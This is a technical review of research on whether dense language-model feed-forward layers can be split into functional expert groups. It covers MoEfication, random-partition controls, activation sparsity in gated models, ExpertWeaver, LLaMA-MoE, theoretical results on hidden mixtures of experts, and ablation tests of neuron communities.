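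Running time fell proportionally less than the number of neurons used, because attention still runs in full. With 25% of the feed-forward parameters, T5-Large ran about twice as fast on a CPU and 1.2 times as fast on a GPU. Using 20% of the neurons lowered the average score over ten datasets by 1.5 points. Further fine-tuning the output weights reduced that drop to 0.3 points.

The conversion resembles a sufficiency test in which the neurons that stay on change with every token. The choice of neurons has to depend on the input. When Zhang and colleagues instead permanently deleted the smallest weights from T5-Large, accuracy on SST-2 fell much further. But high accuracy after conversion can't establish separability, because each model was fine-tuned and tested on the same single task, so the results couldn't show damage to other functions.

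### The random control

Zhang and colleagues conclude that T5's layers were mixtures of experts all along, but their own control weakens this claim. They also cut the layers of T5-Large into blocks of 32 neurons in the original order, which amounts to a random partition because the order carries no information. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the model running 20% of its feed-forward neurons in each case.

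| Groups | How the program chose which groups to run | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer | Ran everything | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | True summed activations | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | Trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Random | Input vector of one random member | 65.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| Clustered input vectors | Trained router | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Co-activation | True summed activations | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
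| Co-activation | Trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Co-activation | Input vector of one random member | 85.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

With a trained router, random groups kept 98%, 94% and 92% of the full model's accuracy on the three tests. Most of the method's success therefore comes from sparsity. If only a few neurons fire, a program can skip most of the layer no matter how the neurons are grouped.

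An average MNLI input activated 2.44% of T5-Large's neurons, or about 100 of the 4,096 in a layer. Running 20% of the layer means using about 26 of the 128 groups, or 832 neurons, eight times as many as were active. If the 100 active neurons were scattered at random, they would land in roughly 70 groups, and the 26 fullest would contain a little over half of them. Choosing groups by summed activation favours those with the strongest neurons, so the share of the total activation would be higher. Many active neurons would still be left out, yet using random groups chosen by their true sums lost only 2.2 points on MNLI, so the model evidently didn't need all of its active neurons for these tasks.

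With the trained router, random groups scored 2.1, 5.4 and 6.3 points below the full model on the three tests, while co-activation groups scored 0.8, 2.0 and 2.3 points below it, so grouping by co-activation removed a little over 60% of the drop on each test. Much of this benefit came from making the right groups easier for the router to pick. When the program chose groups by their true sums, co-activation groups beat random ones by only 0.4, 1.8 and 0.8 points, compared with 1.3, 3.4 and 4.0 points with the trained router.

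The best evidence that the co-activation groups are coherent comes from the crudest method of choosing groups, in which the program represents each group by the input vector of one randomly chosen member. With random groups, this method gave accuracies not far above guessing on MNLI and RACE, since one neuron is a poor guide to 31 unrelated ones. With co-activation groups, accuracy was 19 to 32 points higher, which suggests that one neuron can represent its group to a considerable extent, as expected if the members tend to activate together. All of these comparisons use a single random partition, however, so it's unclear how much the smaller differences would vary with another one.

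Later papers still differ on the value of grouping. *MoE-Prism* (2025) divides the experts of existing MoE models into smaller units, and argues that splitting them without regard to co-activation could spread a token's activation across many units. *Dense to MoE Adaptation for Compact Vision Language Action Policies* (2026) cuts the layers of robot-control models into consecutive slices, like the random control in MoEfication.

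Szatkowski and colleagues tested the role of sparsity directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with a penalty on its activations $a_i$ in each layer:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |a_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

If $m$ neurons are equally active and the rest are inactive, this expression equals $m$, so the penalty pushes the model to use fewer neurons. Although the penalty has no term for functions or groups, MoEfication worked better as the model became sparser.

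A layer can be sparse, and easy to split into experts, without its neurons having sorted the inputs into useful categories. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) tested the hypothesis that sparsity arises because sensible labels give the training data an orderly structure. The experiment used a Vision Transformer, an image classifier made of transformer blocks, trained on a large photograph collection with random labels. The hypothesis predicts dense activations under these conditions. With entirely random labels, the later layers did become denser, but the early layers became sparser.

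Retraining the model after the split makes its performance even weaker evidence about the original groups. In *MoEBERT*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) divided each feed-forward layer of BERT-base, an early language model, into four experts of 768 neurons, then trained the resulting model to imitate the original. They put the 512 neurons with the largest estimated effect on the loss in all four experts and filled the remaining places with the next most important neurons. A random split did much worse, and sharing the least important neurons did worse still. But assigning each word in the vocabulary to a random expert in advance worked about as well as using a trained router. The experts seem to have performed well because each contained the generally important neurons and adapted during retraining, not because the original layer already contained four specialized groups.

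### Whether the experts have functions

Zhang and colleagues ran a converted version of the smallest T5 on SST-2, using 20% of its experts for each input. Some experts ran on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%. In the last encoder layer, the inputs of a rarely used expert resembled one another more than they resembled the inputs of other experts, but this was not true of the most used experts. These results are a first hint that the layer contains both general and specialised experts. Some later methods build this distinction into the conversion. For example, *ExpertWeaver* (2026) converts models without ReLU by putting the most universally active neurons into a shared expert and clustering only the others.

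In their 2023 paper on emergent modularity, Zhang and colleagues asked what the experts specialise in. They used MoEfication only to assign T5's neurons to groups, 16 per layer, and left the model itself unchanged. They then measured how well each neuron in the encoder could perform 576 small classification jobs, which they call sub-functions:

- 529 ask which of two senses a word has in a sentence.
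- 39 ask whether a statement of some relation between two things is true. The false statements come from true ones with one of the two things replaced at random.
- 8 come from standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment or recognising a paraphrase.

A neuron's score on a sub-function is its average precision. The experimenters take the neuron's highest activation on any token in each text and rank the texts by this value. For each positive example, they calculate the share of positive examples among the texts from the top of the ranking down to that one. The average precision is the mean of these shares. If the ranking of four texts is positive, negative, positive, negative, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. Since low activation might also indicate a category, they rank the texts in reverse too and keep the higher of the two scores. They interpret a score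 of 0.5 as useless for the sub-function and 1 as perfect.

For every sub-function, Zhang and colleagues marked the best 1% of neurons in each layer and counted how many each expert contained. They added up these counts over all the sub-functions of one type, such as the 529 word-sense distinctions. An expert counted as functional if the probability of a total at least that high was below 0.001, assuming that the marked neurons of each sub-function fall into experts independently and at random. The table gives the share of experts that passed.

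| Model and groups | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained T5, co-activation groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

The second row is the right baseline. If the test's assumptions held, only about 0.1% of random groups should pass, but a quarter of them passed for word senses because sub-functions of the same type share neurons. Suppose the same neurons were the best 1% for all 529 word-sense distinctions. An expert of 200 neurons would contain two of them on average, but about one expert in seven would contain four or more by chance. The test would count those neurons 529 times, as if each count were independent evidence, and classify the expert as functional.

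Co-activation groups were 1.3 times as likely as random groups to be functional for word senses, 3.5 times as likely for facts and 17 times as likely for tasks. Random groups would have produced three-quarters of the figure for word senses. The ratio for tasks is much more impressive, although it is based on only eight sub-functions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each sub-function separately, which avoids counting the same neurons repeatedly. Random groups now passed 0.1% of the time, as expected by chance. Co-activation groups passed 3.0% of the time for word senses, 3.8% for facts and 3.9% for tasks. These rates are at least 30 times chance, so neurons specialised for the same sub-function do tend to fall in the same experts. But with 16 experts per layer, each sub-function has roughly one specialised expert in every two layers. The Switch Transformer's experts, which existed throughout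 its training, passed about three to five times as often. Neurons therefore seem to be less sharply grouped by function in a dense model than in one designed with experts.

Using co-activation groups for this test is also somewhat circular. Two neurons with identical activations would have the same average precision on every sub-function, so an algorithm that groups neurons that fire together tends to group neurons with similar scores. The results show that the groups generalise beyond the texts used to form them, but the test measures selectivity, which the clustering already measured indirectly.

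In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) studied a Vision Transformer and the language model Mistral 7B, which does not use ReLU. They first selected neurons by their activity on particular kinds of text or image compared with a broader sample. They then tested whether these neurons fell into a few of MoEfication's clusters, built in this case from the input weights alone. They counted the selected neurons in each cluster and summarised the distribution with a score that is 0.5 if the neurons are spread evenly and 1 if a single cluster contains them all.

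In both models, the selected neurons were more concentrated after training than in randomly initialised copies. In Mistral, the match was closer in the early and late layers than in the middle ones, while in the Vision Transformer it was closest in the early layers. Pochinkov and colleagues call the correspondence "clear but incomplete". Their control is weak because random vectors in thousands of dimensions have almost no clusters. Their ablations removed the selected neurons rather than the clusters, so the results don't show what the clusters do.

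### Disrupting the functional experts

Zhang and colleagues did intervene on experts in T5, this time dividing each layer into 96 experts instead of 16. They ranked the experts by how well their neurons predicted the answers on four datasets covering film-review sentiment, paraphrases, grammatical acceptability and duplicate questions. Then they added random noise to the activations of the highest-ranked experts in the last four encoder layers, where neurons had been best at predicting task labels. Disrupting 10% of the experts in these layers, or about 3% of those in the whole encoder, cut average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model no better than random guessing.

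They compared this with adding noise to the same number of individual neurons, chosen at random or by their own scores. Once the noise covered more than 6% of the neurons, adding it to whole experts did more damage than adding it to the highest-scoring individual neurons. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons in an expert cooperate, which would make experts working units and not just groups of neurons that fire on the same texts.

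Other explanations are possible. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen experts, so it can't separate the effect of choosing functional experts from the effect of disrupting whole groups. The same amount of noise also does more damage in a neuron with a longer output vector, and some experts may contain more such neurons than others.

Adding noise is also a problem because most of T5's neurons are inactive on a given input, so the noise mainly switches inactive neurons on. In Li and Janson's terms, this is largely spoofing rather than deletion. In a ReLU model, setting the experts' activations to zero would have been a gentler and more informative test of necessity.

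Even if the damage is real, it isn't limited to the tasks used to choose the experts. Zhang and colleagues also tested the disrupted model on five datasets that played no part in the ranking, covering inference between sentences, questions about a passage and related tasks. Accuracy fell on these too, and disrupting whole experts again did more damage than disrupting individual neurons. Zhang and colleagues considered this a success because it showed that the experts matter beyond the data used to find them. In a damage matrix, however, it would be off-diagonal damage. The experts could contribute something that all nine datasets need, such as recognising the format of a question. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the experts are important than that they are separable. Because the ranking combined four tasks, the experiment also had no separate group of experts for each task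 whose effects could be compared.

An experiment on the Switch Transformer came closer to testing separate tasks. For each of seven tasks, Zhang and colleagues restricted the model's last four layers to either the functional experts for that task or an equal number of non-functional ones, then trained the restricted model briefly on 128 examples of the task. Average accuracy was 74.5% with the functional experts, 72.8% with the non-functional ones and 73.2% without any restriction. The functional experts did better than the non-functional ones on all seven tasks, but by less than a point on three of them. After a little retraining, the model could do almost as well without the experts that seemed to specialise in a task. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how the experts chosen for one task performed on the other six.

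Researchers have made that comparison in much smaller networks. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained networks on several artificial rules at once, such as calculations on binary sequences, and extracted a subnetwork for chosen rules. The subnetworks kept higher accuracy on their own rules than on the omitted ones. They still had some accuracy on the omitted rules, and how much depended on the type of task. The researchers attribute this to computations the rules share.

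## Splitting current models, whose neurons are rarely silent

MoEfication depends on neurons that output exactly zero, and even in 2021 some popular models didn't have them. BERT-Large, for example, uses GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU. Zhang and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU and retrained the model for 400 steps before splitting it. Developers can do the same with newer models, but Szatkowski and colleagues warn in their 2025 study of activation sparsity that this often requires more training and may lower the model's quality. Retraining also makes it harder to tell whether the groups existed in the original model.

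The recipe has problems without ReLU because activations can be negative and are rarely zero. Suppose two neurons in a gated layer have activations of 3 and −3 on a token. Both are strongly active, yet the token adds −9 to the co-activation weight between them. A group of these two neurons would have a summed activation of zero, so a router trained on such sums would skip it, regardless of how much the pair contributes to the layer's output. Taking absolute values solves the sign problem, but then every pair of neurons is at least slightly co-active on every token and no group is ever silent.

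### Measuring sparsity without zeros

Szatkowski and colleagues therefore measure how many neurons they can set to zero without much loss of accuracy. For each token, they keep the smallest set of neurons in a layer whose absolute activations add up to at least a share $p$ of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. If the activations are 5, −3, 1, 0.6 and −0.4, the total is 10. With $p=0.8$ they keep the first two neurons, for a sparsity of 60%, and with $p=0.9$ they keep the first three, for a sparsity of 40%. They try a range of values for $p$, using the same value in every layer. The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model's average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge, reading and common sense is at least 99% of the original.

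The table gives their results for pretrained models from three open families: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In the last column, the rule ranks neurons by their gate value alone and sets the smallest gate values to zero.

| Model | Critical sparsity, full activation | Critical sparsity, gate only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 28% |
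| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 40% |

The gate value is a poorer guide than the full activation, which is the gate value multiplied by the "up" value. A neuron with a gate value of 0.1 and an "up" value of 20 has an activation of 2, while one with a gate value of 1 and an "up" value of 0.5 has an activation of only 0.5. Removing the neuron with the lower gate value would therefore remove the one with the higher activation. But computing the full activations takes two-thirds of the layer's computation, compared with one-third for the gate values, so some methods for speeding up models use the gate values instead.

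Larger models generally tolerate more sparsity, but the trend is uneven. Qwen2.5 3B, for example, tolerates 71%, more than the 32B model. Tolerance also varies between tasks and changes with later training. For Gemma 3 27B, it rises from 74% to 84% in the instruction-tuned version. The experts in the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B are about as sparse as dense layers. Dividing a layer into experts evidently doesn't remove its sparsity, which is another reason not to treat sparsity as a sign of hidden experts.

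By these figures, a gated model is harder to split than T5, which was so sparse that even random groups kept most of its accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 48% of its neurons to keep 99% of its accuracy. If those neurons were scattered at random, a group of 32 would contain about 15 of them, and very few groups would contain fewer than 7. Skipping almost any group would then remove neurons that the model needs. A gated model therefore needs well-chosen groups, so converting one without retraining is a more demanding test of whether its neurons form groups whose members matter on the same tokens.

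### Building experts from gate activations

*ExpertWeaver* is a method for doing this. It builds both the experts and the router from the gates, with no training:

1. Run the model on five examples from each of more than 40 tasks, including translation, summarisation and judging sentiment. For each neuron, record the average gate value over the tokens of each example. This list of averages is the neuron's profile.
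2. Measure how much each neuron's activity varies between tasks. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of its average absolute gate value across tasks, divided by the mean. A neuron that averages 1 on every task scores 0, and a neuron that averages 2 on half the tasks and 0 on the others scores 1. Neurons above 0.6 count as specialised.
3. Set the size of the shared expert, which runs on every token, separately for each layer. If a share $r$ of the layer's neurons is specialised, the shared expert gets a share $0.7-0.5r$ of the neurons.
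4. Fill the shared expert with the neurons that are most active on average, which the paper calls universal neurons.
5. Sort the remaining neurons into equal-sized routed experts by applying balanced k-means to their profiles.
6. Represent each routed expert by the average of its neurons' gate vectors. For a new token, compute the dot product of its vector with each of these averages and run the experts with the highest results.

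If 40% of a layer's neurons are specialised, the shared expert gets half of the layer. With the layer divided into 64 blocks, 32 are shared and the other 32 are routed experts. To skip a quarter of the layer, the model runs 48 blocks per token, made up of the 32 shared blocks and 16 routed ones, so two-thirds of the neurons that run are the same for every token. As in MoEfication, the model adds up the experts' outputs with weight one.

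In Qwen2.5-7B, the first and last layers consist mostly of neurons with steady activity, while the middle layers contain many specialised ones. Adapting the shared expert's size to each layer gave better results than a fixed size on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In a middle layer, related tasks activated similar sets of specialised neurons. Like the scores for T5's experts, this is evidence of selectivity, but the paper doesn't ablate an expert to find out on which tasks performance drops.

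The main results are averages over MMLU and four tests of school science and common sense. LLM-Pruner and FLAP permanently remove the parts of a model that seem least important. CMoE is another method that converts dense models into experts without training.

| Method | Share skipped or removed | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0% | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| Neurons chosen one by one by gate value | 50% | 68.2 | 72.9 |
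| Experts built from gate profiles | 25% | 60.4 | 67.0 |
| CMoE | 25% | 57.2 | Not tested |
| LLM-Pruner | 25% | 48.2 | 65.0 |
| FLAP | 25% | 45.8 | 58.7 |

*ExpertWeaver* beats the other methods that skip or remove a quarter, but the second row of the table is more informative about modularity. When the program picked neurons individually for each token, Llama 3 8B lost 4.6 points with half of them skipped. When it had to pick whole experts, the model lost 12.4 points with only a quarter skipped. For Qwen2.5-7B, the losses were 2.3 and 8.2 points. Evidently, either the neurons that matter on a given token are spread over many of these experts, or the router often picks the wrong experts. On T5, Zhang and colleagues distinguished these two problems by also choosing groups by their true activations. A similar run here would show how much of the loss comes from the grouping.

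The router may well be part of the problem, because it works only to the extent that the neurons in an expert respond alike. Suppose an expert has two neurons whose gate vectors give dot products of 4 and −4 with a token's vector. SiLU turns these into about 3.93 and −0.07, so the first neuron's gate is strongly active. But the router uses the average of the two dot products, which is zero, so it scores the expert as idle.

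The method may also not find the best groups. Averaging over all the tokens of an example hides which neurons are active together, so a neuron that responds to the verbs in a text and one that responds to its numbers can have identical profiles. The shared expert also doesn't quite match its description, because variation between tasks determines its size but average activity determines its members. A neuron with a gate value of 10 on one task in ten and 0 on the rest has a higher average than a neuron with a steady 0.5, so it would enter the shared expert first, even though it is more specialised.

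None of the training-free tests includes a random partition, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. One useful control would keep the shared expert and shuffle only the neurons in the routed experts. Until that is tested, the lead over the other methods could come mainly from always running the most active neurons, which requires no division of labour among the rest.

### Random experts can specialise later

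A random partition did feature in an earlier attempt to convert a gated model, and it won. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA-MoE*, split the feed-forward layers of Llama 2 7B and then continued training it. They compared four ways of forming the experts:

- dividing the neurons at random;
- clustering the neurons' "up" vectors with balanced k-means, as in the version of MoEfication that uses only weights;
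- giving each expert the neurons most important for one cluster of texts, so that a neuron could belong to several experts;
- putting the neurons that most of the experts needed into a shared block and distributing the others by importance.

The random partition had the best average score. The clustered one was so far behind that Zhu and colleagues stopped training it after 15 billion tokens. They suggest that the router and the experts learn together, and that starting from a structured partition may bias this process and make it harder for the model to recover.

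This is only limited evidence against natural groups in Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues formed the groups before further training but compared them only once it was under way, so the scores don't show how much of the original model each partition preserved. They also thought that judging the results properly required at least 15 to 20 billion tokens, which the clustered version barely reached. And they clustered the "up" vectors, although the gate vectors determine whether a neuron is open or shut, so better groups might exist that this method can't find.

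The result shows that a converted model can perform well after enough training even if its experts began as arbitrary sets of neurons. The final models used random experts and trained on 200 billion tokens. The best of them averaged 57.7 on a range of tests, compared with 56.4 for the strongest dense model that used a similar number of parameters per token. In the deeper layers, its experts had also come to prefer particular kinds of text. Code from GitHub, for instance, went to similar experts to those used for scientific papers and programming questions. Since the partition was random, this specialisation must have developed during the further training. So if a converted and retrained model sends code and prose to different experts, that isn't evidence that the dense model had separate parts for them.

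The same caution applies to the version of *ExpertWeaver* that includes further training. Two of its 64 experts are shared, and it runs 14 of the 62 routed ones per token. (*LLaMA-MoE v2* (2024) had already used a shared expert in a converted gated model, building it from the neurons that most experts needed.) After 200 billion tokens of training, the converted Qwen2.5-7B averaged 63.5 on eight tests. The original averaged 72.5, and OLMoE, a model built with experts from the start, averaged 58.9 after 500 billion tokens. Much of the lead over OLMoE probably comes from the starting model, since converting the weaker OLMo-7B with the same method also gave 58.9.

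*ExpertWeaver* reports a lower training loss for its method than for a "LLaMA-MoE" starting point over the first 5,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens. It's unclear whether this is the missing comparison with random groups, because Zhu and colleagues used random groups in their final LLaMA-MoE models, but *ExpertWeaver* describes their method as clustering. Even if the groups were random, the shared experts could account for the difference.

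### Secret mixtures of experts

The experts described so far are groups of a model's existing neurons. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) instead asks whether a sparse mixture of experts could reproduce the function a dense layer computes, even if the experts aren't built from that layer's neurons. He argues that the answer depends on the layer's inputs.

His first theorem concerns inputs with no special structure. Let the input $x$ have $d$ dimensions, each drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with variance $1/d$, so that the squared length of $x$ averages 1. The function to copy is the identity, which simply returns $x$. The mixture has $m$ experts, of which $k$ run on each input with equal weights, and each expert has $w$ neurons. The theorem states that there are positive constants $c$ and $c'$, the same for every $d$, such that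 if

$$kw<\frac d2\quad\text{and}\quad m^k\le e^{cd},$$

then the mixture's mean squared error is greater than $c'$. Making the layer wider therefore doesn't help, as long as fewer than $d/2$ neurons run at once and the number of possible combinations of experts stays within the limit.

To see why, suppose $d=1{,}000$ and a mixture runs 400 neurons at a time. For a given choice of experts, the output depends on $x$ only through 400 dot products, so inputs that differ only in the remaining 600 dimensions produce the same output. The router's choice carries some information about those dimensions, since each combination of experts covers its own region of the input space. The mixture could copy the input well if each region were very narrow in the directions that don't affect its experts' dot products. But a Gaussian spreads its probability so evenly over all directions that each such region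 contains very little probability, and covering the space would take more combinations than the theorem allows.

Real activations seem to have more structure, which is the reason sparse autoencoders work. Boix-Adsera's second theorem assumes that every input is a combination of at most $k$ directions from a dictionary of $m$, and that these directions are nearly perpendicular. A mixture with one neuron per expert can then approximate any linear map $A$. Write $\hat v_i$ for direction $i$, scaled to length 1, and $S(x)$ for the set of directions present in $x$. Then

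$$Ax\approx\sum_{i\in S(x)}(\hat v_i\cdot x)\,A\hat v_i.$$

Each term needs a single neuron, which measures how much of direction $i$ the input contains and outputs $A$ applied to that component. The router runs only the experts for the directions that are present. If the directions are exactly perpendicular, the two sides are equal. For example, if the input is always one of 1,000 perpendicular vectors, 1,000 one-neuron experts can copy it perfectly with only one running at a time, while a dense layer would have to run at least 1,000 neurons.

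The theorem assumes a router that recognises the directions in each input. Work on sparse autoencoders suggests that taking dot products and keeping the largest few does this reasonably well. Trained feed-forward layers aren't linear, although Boix-Adsera extends the result to some polynomials in which the directions interact in simple ways. Experiments are needed to test whether the result holds for real layers.

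He tested this by distillation, which means training a new "student" network to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. He copied a layer from the middle of each of three small language models, Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M. He ran Wikipedia text through each model and collected about 4 million of the chosen layer's input vectors. Some students were ordinary dense layers with fewer neurons, and others were mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 one-neuron experts plus a small shared expert that always ran. As a control, he repeated the experiment on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones.

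On real inputs, the mixtures copied the layer better than dense students with the same number of active neurons. In the best cases, for Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, a mixture matched a dense student with eight times as many active neurons. On the Gaussian control inputs, the mixtures had little or no advantage. A mixture stores far more parameters than a dense student with equally many active neurons, but the extra parameters alone can't explain the advantage, because the mixtures had them in the Gaussian runs too. Simple correlations between dimensions can't explain it either, because the Gaussian inputs had the same correlations. The advantage must depend on finer structure in the activations, as the theory predicts.

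The shared expert helped here as well. With 256 active neurons in total, a mixture copying the Pythia-70M layer left 3.0% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained without a shared expert, and 2.3% when half the active neurons belonged to one.

These results concern the function that the layer computes and don't reveal groups among its neurons. The students' neurons are newly trained, and even the smaller mixtures have more experts than the original layer has neurons, so the experts can't be a partition of that layer. They therefore don't identify neurons to ablate in the original model. If each expert follows a dictionary direction, as in the theorem, superposition could spread its counterpart in the original across many neurons. A layer could then be a mixture of experts in Boix-Adsera's sense even if its neurons can't be divided into modules. The experiment measured only how well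 a student copied one layer's output, not how a language model would perform with the student in place of that layer. The largest model had 410 million parameters.

### Built-in experts don't guarantee modules

Even a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model may not have a separable part for each subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard MoE model on a trillion tokens, with 128 experts in each layer, of which 8 ran per token. For a domain such as physics or history, they kept only the experts in each layer that the router favoured on a few sample questions, then tested the remaining model on that domain. This is a sufficiency test in which the groups are whole experts.

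Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 15. The full model scored 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a 15-point drop removes most of its margin over guessing. A more elaborate method of choosing experts did better with larger subsets, but accuracy still fell sharply as the subsets shrank. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts they used, the groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions and proper names. A physics text contains all of these, so processing it requires experts from across the model.

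They then trained a second model, EMO, with the same architecture and data but a different routing rule. During training, the router averages its scores over a whole document, picks a pool of the highest-scoring experts, and lets the document's tokens use only those. The pool size varies randomly between documents, so the model learns to work with subsets of many sizes. The documents aren't labeled by subject, and the rule relies instead on most documents sticking to one subject.

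EMO lost about 1 point when it kept only a quarter of its experts, and about 3 when it kept an eighth. Its groups of tokens now matched topics such as health and US politics. The full model did about as well as the standard one on MMLU (42.8%) and slightly worse on some other tests, including school mathematics problems, where it solved 12.0% compared with 13.9%. Randomly chosen subsets soon fell to the level of guessing, so the choice of experts mattered, but showing that the physics experts are specific to physics would take a full damage matrix.

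The standard model's failure shows that sending each token to a few experts isn't enough to gather a subject's knowledge in one place. The result doesn't carry over directly to dense models, because MoE training penalizes using some experts much more than others. This encourages the model to spread tokens across its experts, and dense models have no such penalty. Wang and colleagues also tried introducing the document rule late in a standard model's training, which produced some modularity, but less than using the rule from the start.

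## Finding groups across layers without naming a function first

Methods that split one layer at a time miss groups that span layers, and methods that start from a list of functions can find groups only for those functions. Shilov and colleagues tried to avoid both limits with neuron community discovery, which they ran on Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded which neurons influence the same predictions, clustered those neurons into "communities", and tested the communities by ablation before asking what each one does.

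### Which neurons matter together

Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts, half of them from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. They added about half a million prompts of particular kinds, such as code, quiz questions and text in other languages. For each prompt, they scored every feed-forward neuron at the last token by its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They excluded the last two of the model's 32 layers from the search because influence there was spread over more neurons, even on a single prompt.

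The next step is a graph that links two neurons if they often appear in these top fives together. A raw count would favour popular neurons, which appear together often simply because each appears often. The link weight is therefore a z-score, which compares the count $c_{ij}$ with what the two neurons' individual frequencies would lead one to expect:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}-\text{expected count}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

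Suppose two popular neurons each appear on one million of the ten million prompts. If they were independent, they would share about 100,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 315, so sharing 101,000 gives a z-score of 3.2. Two rare neurons that each appear on 1,000 prompts would share 0.1 prompts on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so sharing five gives a z-score of about 15. The graph keeps links with a z-score of at least 8 and a count of at least 5, so it would link the rare pair and not the popular one. Without the minimum count, three shared prompts would be enough to link the rare pair, with a z-score of 9, and those prompts might be near-copies of one another. MoEfication's co-activation weights don't correct for how often each neuron appears.

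### Choosing the resolution

An algorithm called Leiden then divides the graph into communities. It looks for the division that maximises

$$\sum_{C}\left(\sum_{i<j\,\in\,C}z_{ij}\;-\;\gamma\,\frac{|C|(|C|-1)}{2}\right)$$

where the outer sum runs over the communities $C$. Each community gains the weight of its internal links and loses $\gamma$, the resolution, for every pair of members. Merging two communities therefore pays off only if the average weight between their members exceeds $\gamma$.

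For example, four neurons might form two pairs, with a weight of 300 within each pair and 50 on each link between the pairs. At $\gamma=32$, the best division puts all four neurons in one community. At $\gamma=64$, it puts each pair in its own community, and at $\gamma=512$, it leaves every neuron on its own. The graph alone doesn't determine which of these divisions is right.

Shilov and colleagues chose among resolutions by coverage, the share of held-out prompts on which at least one community passes their causal tests. They tried 14 values of $\gamma$ between 0.25 and 2,048. The best single value, 256, covered 5.7% of prompts. Pooling the communities from six values, from 32 to 1,024, raised coverage to 10.3%, and pooling all 14 raised it only to 10.4%. They used the six, and repeating the search on the training prompts picked the same set. Each resolution assigns a neuron to at most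 one community, but the same neuron can appear in several of the pooled communities, so the collection is not a partition of the model.

After clustering, they removed the always-active neurons and discarded communities of more than 128 neurons. They tested the remaining communities on another ten million prompts for necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity, as described earlier.

A community doesn't have to pass in all its layers at once. One with neurons in layers 2, 5 and 8 can pass in any one of them, in 2 and 5, in 5 and 8, or in all three. Communities that span many layers therefore get many chances to pass. This makes the shuffled control important, because the shuffled groups occupy the same layers and get the same chances.

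Communities built from co-activation alone, without gradients, covered slightly fewer prompts than the shuffled control groups did. The comparison somewhat favors the shuffled groups, because they consist of influential neurons, taken from attribution-based communities that had already passed the test on at least one prompt.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community raises the probability of words that start with a vowel after the article "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the community, the top prediction is "crucial". The part of this community that Shilov and colleagues studied most closely has six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

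To see how much of the behaviour depends on these neurons, they sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed its tests on them. The table gives the median KL divergence from the intact model and the average change in the probability of the intact model's top prediction. That probability averaged 0.57 before any intervention.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in probability |
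|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-active neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-active neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six layers contain 86,016 feed-forward neurons, but on most of these prompts the model can work with only ten of them. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing them together with nearly all the others. This may be because some of the other neurons favour words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

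Removing the six had no effect on a few prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an example". The model may complete these from memory, in which case it doesn't need a rule about vowels.

To find out how the six share the work, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts that the community had passed and kept each of its 64 possible subsets, while the other neurons in the six layers, apart from the always-active ones, stayed off. Some of the results, with each neuron named by its layer:

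| Members kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has more effect on its own than any other member, yet the remaining five do just as well without it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, meaning that the members contribute unequally to the same outcome and several different combinations are enough to produce it. The other feed-forward neurons in these layers were already off, so they can't have compensated for a missing member. The value for the full community is low partly because only prompts with a value of at most 0.2 could pass the selection.

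A community may consist of neurons that can nearly replace one another, or it may depend on a single neuron. In one community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Clustering alone doesn't show which kind a community is.

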